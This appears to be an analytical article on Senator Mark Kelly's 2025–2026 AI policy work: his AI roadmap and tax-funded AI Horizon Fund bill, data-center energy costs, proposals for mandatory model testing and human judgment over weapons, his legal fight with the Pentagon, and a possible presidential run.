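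A job transition is a move from one kind of work to another. A bookkeeper who leaves on Friday and starts as a medical assistant on Monday has made one without being unemployed for a day. Transitions are counted over a period of years, while unemployment is measured at a given moment. Suppose 12 million people changed occupation at a steady rate between 2023 and 2030, and each spent three months without a job. About 430,000 of them would be unemployed at any one time. If all 12 million were unemployed at once, they would make up about 7 percent of the American labor force, in addition to everyone already looking for work.

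The McKinsey figure therefore does not support Kelly's warning, although mass unemployment could still happen for reasons the 2023 estimate did not capture. The two situations also call for different policies. Training helps if there are jobs to move into, as the roadmap assumes when it describes demand growing in some fields and shrinking in others. If millions of people could not find any work, they would need income support far more than courses. (The roadmap could have used another check in general. It dates the first Moon landing to 1960, nine years early, which is a strange mistake in a paper from an astronaut's office.)

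### Who pays for data centers

Utilities usually pay for new power plants and lines by raising rates for all their customers. If a utility builds for a data center that then closes or needs less power than expected, households and small businesses keep paying for the equipment. Kelly proposed that the companies that need new infrastructure fund it and carry that risk.

Kelly cited estimates that data centers used about 4 percent of the country's electricity, up from less than 2 percent in 2018, and could use as much as 12 percent by 2030. He wanted data centers to install batteries and backup generators that could support the grid when demand peaked. He also wanted more geothermal and nuclear power, because he thought solar panels and batteries could not reliably supply the industry alone. He pushed for faster permits, which he had also sought for chip factories.

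A data center can use 5 million gallons of water a day for cooling, enough by the roadmap's comparison to supply 10,000 to 50,000 people. That is a serious matter in a dry state like Arizona, but Kelly proposed less on water than on power. He recommended public reporting of each site's water use and research into cooling systems that need less water.

The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, criticized the roadmap most specifically on this subject. *Democrats pivot on AI* notes that AI companies already pay electricity bills, and argues that if those bills do not cover the cost of serving them, state and local regulators can change how utilities set rates without a federal fund. The foundation also thought Kelly was wrong to see the problem as a shortage of capital. It blamed rigid utility regulation, which it said gives data centers too little reason to shift their work to hours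 when power is plentiful. It argued that federal financing would leave that regulation in place and move more of the risk to taxpayers.

The point about rates is a good one, because a separate rate for very large customers could do much of what Kelly wanted without an act of Congress, provided that regulators got the costs right. Kelly meant AI companies to provide the fund's money, so the warning about taxpayers would apply if their contributions fell short after the government had committed to projects. He did not say who would cover the gap.

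### Testing models before release

AI for America devoted two pages to safety. Kelly mentioned the risks that chatbots pose to teenagers' mental health and the use of AI for fraud, and wrote that developers must test new models rigorously before releasing them. As one approach, he suggested requiring red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm. Trusted outside organizations would do the testing, including government agencies with support from the fund. He thought the national laboratories were suitable because they have decades of experience with sensitive work.

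He did not say which models would need testing or whether the government could block the release of a model that failed. If the rule required only a test, a company could still release a model that failed it.

Half of the chapter is a list of questions. Kelly asked how the military should use AI on the battlefield, how to protect children, and how to prevent the use of AI in crime and election interference. He also asked who should be accountable when AI causes harm and how governments should respond to serious incidents. He answered none of these questions in detail. His main argument for safety was that people who do not trust AI will not use it. A survey by the accounting firm KPMG had found that only 41 percent of Americans were willing to trust it.

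### Reception

Nearly two dozen public figures endorsed the plan, according to The Center Square's *U.S. Sen. Mark Kelly presents ‘AI for America’ roadmap*. Julie Su, a former labor secretary, liked that it would make those who profit from AI share the gains with workers. Jon Shirley, a former president of Microsoft, said companies and the market could not solve retraining and electricity supply problems on their own. Crow, whose university had gained from the CHIPS Act, also supported the plan. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called it a "commonsense principle" that companies benefiting from AI should contribute.

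Barack Obama wrote that the country needed more ideas like Kelly's. The Teamsters union praised him for giving organized labor a seat at the table, and Third Way, a centrist Democratic group that often disagrees with unions, was also pleased. The plan included no tax rates, which made it easier for them to agree. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was more measured, calling the roadmap "a good starting point" and saying that AI's current direction needed much more oversight.

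The Reason Foundation complained more broadly that Kelly had replaced regulation with redistribution. It contrasted his plan with Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had centered on safety, and suggested that Democrats were changing course after setbacks in the states. Colorado had just delayed its law on high-risk AI systems, and a federal judge had blocked a California law against election deepfakes. The foundation objected to singling out one industry's profits for public spending when AI companies pay taxes like any other business. It warned that too large a levy would leave companies with less to invest in research. It conceded that the Universal Service Fund, through which telecommunications companies subsidize phone and internet service in rural areas, was a precedent.

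That fairly describes the roadmap's emphasis, but Kelly still supported regulation. He suggested mandatory red-teaming and wanted rules against intrusive surveillance of workers and abusive management by software. The foundation noted his plans to involve unions in how companies design and use AI, and wondered how much of a change this was. Its complaint about "scant details" is harder to answer, because the roadmap did not give enough information to work out what a given company would owe. At the launch he said only that legislation would come "eventually" and that he hoped for Republican support, which he would need because Republicans controlled both houses of Congress. He still gave no date for a bill at Brookings in 2026, MeriTalk reported. That September he followed the roadmap with the Make AI Work for Americans Act, which included three taxes to pay for the fund.

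## AI legislation, military AI and the Pentagon dispute, 2026

In November 2025, two months after he published his AI roadmap, Kelly and five other Democratic members of Congress released a video addressed to the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. All six had served in one or the other. They told viewers, "You can refuse illegal orders," and then, "You must refuse illegal orders." President Trump called this seditious behavior, "punishable by DEATH!"

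The video's legal claim was unremarkable, because American troops have a duty to obey only lawful orders. Its weakness was that the six did not name any order they thought illegal, which left service members to guess. According to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon attempt to reduce Mark Kelly’s retired military rank*, the six were referring to National Guard deployments in cities such as Los Angeles and to lethal strikes on boats that the administration said belonged to drug cartels.

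### The Pentagon's case against Kelly

Kelly was the only one of the six who had served long enough to retire from the military. Retired officers who draw a military pension remain subject to military law, so the Pentagon had authority over him that it lacked over the other five. On 5 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, sent Kelly a letter of censure for "conduct unbecoming an officer". Hegseth also told the Navy secretary to recommend whether to lower Kelly's retired rank of captain, which would cut his pension, and warned Kelly that he might face prosecution if he continued. Kelly could write a rebuttal but had no right of appeal, according to an opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia.

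Hegseth's complaint covered more than the video. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Mark Kelly v. Pete Hegseth* (2026) lists the other statements he objected to, including Kelly's criticism of the Guard deployments, the boat strikes and the firing of admirals and generals. A member of the Armed Services Committee would normally discuss these subjects in public.

Federal prosecutors separately sought criminal charges against all six lawmakers, but a grand jury refused to indict them on 10 February. Prosecutors needed 12 votes from a panel of 16 to 23 people and reportedly got none.

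Kelly had sued Hegseth and the Pentagon on 12 January. He argued that the punishment violated his First Amendment right to free speech and that Hegseth had no legal authority to impose it, Axios reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's attempt to punish Kelly over video* (2026). He also relied on the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, which protects what members of Congress say as legislators. This argument is probably weaker, because the Supreme Court has held since 1979 that the clause does not cover newsletters and press releases, and a video for the public seems closer to those than to a Senate speech.

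Courts allow the armed forces to restrict the speech of serving troops for the sake of discipline, and the government argued that the same rule should apply to Kelly as a retired officer. Judge Richard Leon answered that no court had ever extended that rule to retired officers, let alone to one who oversees the military from Congress. "This Court will not be the first to do so!" he wrote. On 12 February he issued a preliminary injunction, which stops the punishment while the case continues.

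Hegseth promised an immediate appeal, writing, "Sedition is sedition, 'Captain.'" The Justice Department gave notice of the appeal on 24 February, and Kelly replied that "these guys don't know when to quit", according to OPB's *Pentagon appeals order blocking Sen. Mark Kelly's punishment* (2026).

At the appeal hearing on 7 May, the government's lawyer argued that retired officers who don't want the obligations of military membership must give up its benefits. He also argued that Kelly's later criticism of military decisions supported Hegseth's conclusion that Kelly had really been telling troops to disobey lawful orders. Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight* described the judges as leaning toward Kelly. The first argument is the more serious one, but it would apply to every military retiree with a pension, however long ago they left. The second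 is hard to reconcile with the video, in which the six spoke only of illegal orders.

The law professor Eugene Volokh told Air & Space Forces Magazine, for its article *Can DOD Limit Retirees' Speech?*, that an appeals court could clarify what retirees may say. He said other judges might find Leon's opinion persuasive but did not have to follow it. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled since the hearing, so Leon's injunction remains in place.

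### From the AI race to electricity bills

Kelly continued to promote his AI plan while the case went on, though in January he doubted that it would sway many voters. In Axios' *Sen. Mark Kelly*, he said that people dealing with rising costs had little interest in an AI race with China, or in promises of future medical breakthroughs "when your kid can't play soccer because you don't have the money". He had stressed the race with China himself when he launched the roadmap. He thought data centers were the most tangible AI issue for voters, but still not among their top three concerns.

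Kelly also criticized Trump's executive order against state AI laws, saying that Trump wanted to stop the states without replacing their laws. He did not defend having separate rules in each state, and he offered to work with Trump on national rules. He hoped the roadmap would become a series of bills during the year.

At the Brookings Institution on 11 March, Kelly spent much of his time on electricity. Urbach (2026), in *Kelly Outlines His Vision For AI Regulation*, reported that Kelly thought technology companies approached communities too late, asking for as much power as 50,000 homes use. "That doesn't go over very well in the desert," Kelly said. Trump had persuaded the major companies to sign a pledge to supply their own power. Kelly dismissed it as a "handshake deal" and said his AI Horizon Fund would help pay for the grid so that homeowners did not have to.

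He later previewed a bill on data centers in a speech excerpted in Senator Mark Kelly's *ICYMI*, a press release. Developers would have to meet the community at the start of a project and make enforceable commitments on matters such as local hiring, infrastructure and utility rates. In return, they would get clear timelines. This offer is more practical than a general promise of benefits, because local opposition can delay a project for years, and Tucson's city council had rejected a large data center the year before. But the preview left open whether a community could still refuse a project after the talks, which is what many opponents want most.

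### "You test. You plan."

Kelly addressed AI safety more directly in a Substack article about an executive order that Trump had dropped after technology executives objected. As Kelly understood it, the order would have created a voluntary process for government agencies to evaluate some of the most capable models before release. He wrote that even this did not go "nearly far enough", and that Trump had given in to "whichever billionaire gets the President on the phone last". Another press release, Senator Mark Kelly's *READ*, contains excerpts from the article.

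Kelly evidently wrote the article before Trump changed course again. In June, Trump signed an order calling for a voluntary framework under which the government could get access to top models up to 30 days before their release, Lawfare later reported. After that, Kelly's complaint that Trump had walked away was out of date, but his objection to a voluntary system still applied.

Kelly argued for AI safeguards by citing his earlier careers in the Navy and at NASA, where, he wrote, "you do not just hope everything works out. You test. You plan." But NASA launched his second shuttle flight over the objections of its top safety official and chief engineer. Kelly still has not said who could stop the release of an AI model that failed its tests.

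### Human judgment over weapons

In June 2026, Kelly took his most concrete step on AI safety that year by adding a provision to the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act that would write an existing Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, into law. The directive, reissued in 2023, requires that weapon systems be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot. The word "appropriate" leaves military officials wide discretion over how closely anyone must supervise a given weapon.

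The Pentagon can rewrite a directive on its own, but only Congress can change a law. On 5 June Trump ordered the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and to update the directive within 90 days. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) write in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Kelly's provision would effectively override that instruction. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Georgia, told them that Congress was responding to fears of civilian deaths with no clear human decision-maker.

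The war with Iran had given an example of what those fears were about. On its first day a missile hit a school and killed 175 people, most of them young girls. The technology scholar Kevin Baker argued that the targeting system, Maven, had relied on outdated information about the building, which had once been part of a military compound. In his account, "people failed to update a database", and others had built a system fast enough to make the mistake deadly. If he is right, a formal requirement for human judgment would not have saved the school. Whoever approves a target also needs correct information and enough time to question it, and Kelly's provision would help only to the extent that officials interpreted "appropriate" to require both.

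The Armed Services Committee adopted Kelly's amendment on 11 June and sent the defense bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9. Kelly voted against the bill because of its $1.15 trillion cost and the administration's lack of transparency, pointing to Trump's decision to go to war with Iran in defiance of Congress. "We cannot write them another blank check," he said.

The amendment was not yet law at the start of December. The Washington Sun reported on 3 December that lawmakers were still considering stricter chip export controls for the defense bill. Kelly's chip-permit language had been dropped from an earlier defense bill at a late stage.

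### The Make AI Work for Americans Act

On 24 September Kelly introduced the bill that would create the AI Horizon Fund. Three new taxes on the largest technology companies would pay for it, as Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) explained:

- a tax on digital advertising revenue
- a tax on AI use, based on the data that AI systems generate
- a tax on AI companies' "excess profits"

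The advertising and profit taxes come from the roadmap. The tax on AI use is new and appears to replace the roadmap's charge for using public resources such as power and water. In March Kelly still described the fund as a way to build the grid, but the programs that Roll Call lists are for workers, entrepreneurs and small businesses. They include paid service jobs that lead to careers requiring human judgment and physical presence.

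Congress would start the fund with $30 billion so that it could begin before the taxes brought in much money. The fund would repay the Treasury over time, but taxpayers would have no certainty about when. A council of AI experts, including people from labor, higher education and workforce training, would oversee the fund.

The bill's most expensive provision may be the one on unemployment insurance, which would raise benefits to at least 75 percent of a worker's previous wages for 26 weeks. Without a dollar cap, someone who had earned $1,000 a week would get at least $750 a week, or $19,500 over the period. State programs typically pay about half of previous wages, up to a weekly maximum. If this worker's state pays $500 a week, the bill would add at least $250 a week, or $6,500 in all.

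At that rate, $30 billion would cover the increase for about 4.6 million people if the fund spent it on nothing else. If 12 million people lost their jobs and claimed for the full 26 weeks, the increase would cost $78 billion. It is unclear whether the taxes could support that, because Kelly's office did not immediately answer Roll Call's question about how much they would raise. If the higher benefit applies to everyone who claims unemployment insurance, officials would not have to decide which layoffs AI had caused, unlike under the roadmap's version, but the cost would jump in any recession, even one unrelated to AI.

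Senator Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) collects many statements in favor of his bill. In one, Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, praised its "admirably detailed revenue proposals". Other supporters include the Teamsters, the American Federation of Teachers, former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, and Stephen Roe Lewis, governor of the Gila River Indian Community, who asked Congress to include tribal governments in AI laws. None of this support came from senators, and the bill had no co-sponsors the day after Kelly introduced it. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will expire and Kelly would have to introduce it again.

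### Other ways to tax AI

In June, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont had proposed a much more drastic tax, which AI companies would pay only once if their yearly sales exceeded $200 million. They would hand over half their equity, in shares, to a public fund that could not sell them. The fund's board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares and could try to stop decisions that threatened large numbers of jobs, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*. A summary of the bill, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, points to Alaska's oil fund, which paid each resident $1,000 in 2025.

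In the House, Sara Jacobs of California and other Democrats proposed an excise tax on major AI companies at a rate that would rise automatically with unemployment, Fortune (2026) reported.

| Proposal | How it raises money | What the money is for |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly | Taxes on digital advertising, AI use and excess profits | Training, paid service jobs, small businesses, unemployment pay |
| Sanders | Half of each large AI company's shares, once | Dividends to the public, education, health care, housing |
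| Jacobs and colleagues | An excise tax that rises with unemployment | Jobs in construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care |

Sanders's plan would give the public a say in what AI companies do, which Kelly's bill would not, but it depends more on the companies' success. Sanders estimated initial payments of about $1,000 per person, or roughly $340 billion a year nationwide, and expected company dividends to fund them, though he acknowledged that many AI companies do not make a profit. Kelly's advertising tax would fall on revenue, so it would bring in money from the start, mostly from established companies.

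Kelly's tax on AI use is harder to defend. It would fall both on a company that replaces its clerks with AI and on an employer whose nurse uses AI to finish her notes sooner, and AI developers could pass much of the cost on to both. AI use is also hard to measure. A minute of video contains far more data than a legal contract, so a tax based on data size would be far higher for the video, even though drafting the contract may displace more paid work.

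Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested a 3 percent tax on revenue from model use and called it a "reasonable solution to the problem", although it was against his economic interest. Taxing revenue would avoid the need to measure data, and 3 percent is probably too little to put off many customers. But the tax wouldn't raise very much. On $100 billion of annual revenue, it would bring in $3 billion a year and take ten years to repay the $30 billion that Kelly's fund would start with.

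### The warnings in the September speech

Kelly announced his bill in a Senate speech on 22 September. The speech was much more alarming than anything in the roadmap, which, as the Reason Foundation noted, gave much less attention to safety than to innovation. He began by recalling a shuttle flight, on which "there's always a catastrophic failure lurking around every corner", and said that crews survive by watching the data and listening to the alarms. Blog for Arizona's *In a Senate Floor Speech, Arizona Senator Mark Kelly Calls* (2026) published long extracts.

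In the starkest line of the speech, Kelly said people inside the industry were discussing "catastrophic damage" and the chance that AI "will kill us all by the end of the decade". He marked the second phrase as a quotation, but the published extracts do not name the speaker. He did not say that he expected this to happen or how likely it was. He also said Arizonans had told him they worried that their children had no future, though he did not make that claim himself, according to O'Sullivan (2026), in *Mark Kelly announces plan for AI regulation*.

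Kelly's own claims were mostly about politics. "Nobody is steering the ship," he said. He accused the White House of lobbying against regulation while Trump called people's fears a "hoax", and he attacked House Speaker Mike Johnson for proposing a summit at some later date and leaving for a seven-week recess. He still wanted the United States to lead in AI, which he thought could help cure diseases.

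Kelly treated the industry's warnings as a reason for Congress to investigate, which is reasonable for someone who does not know whether they are right. But the bill he announced in the speech offered job training and unemployment pay, which would help people who lose their jobs but would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. Mandatory testing would have fitted the speech better. He had already called for it in the roadmap, and had rejected voluntary testing in his Substack article.

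### A possible presidential run

Kelly began to talk publicly about running for president in 2028 after the Pentagon moved to demote him. *In Tucson, Sen. Mark Kelly hints at 2028 bid* (Murray, 2026) described him in August as campaigning around the country with a rising profile among Democrats. Kelly said that month that Giffords would have to support a run, and that she did. When someone in a Maine crowd shouted "president" at him in October, he answered, "We'll see" (Cirrone, 2026, *Democrat's 2-word answer on a possible presidential run draws cheers*).

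Kelly had promised to wait until after the midterm elections to decide whether to run for president. On election night he told reporters that he needed time to ask himself, "am I the right person for this?" A few days later, at a political conference in Washington, he said, "I am thinking about it," and that he had a date in mind for deciding, which he would not reveal, according to Focal News' *Mark Kelly Says He's 'Thinking About' a 2028 Presidential Run* (2026). His Senate seat is also up in 2028, so Democrats would need another candidate to defend it if he ran for president. Ruben Gallego, Arizona's other Democratic senator, is also considering a presidential campaign.

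Kelly had not announced a decision by 19 November, but he was preparing for one. Political Wire's *Mark Kelly Brings Back Top Political Aide* (2026) relayed a Politico report that Emma Brown, who leads the gun-safety group Giffords, would take leave in December to rejoin his political staff while Kelly and his wife "finalize a decision about 2028".
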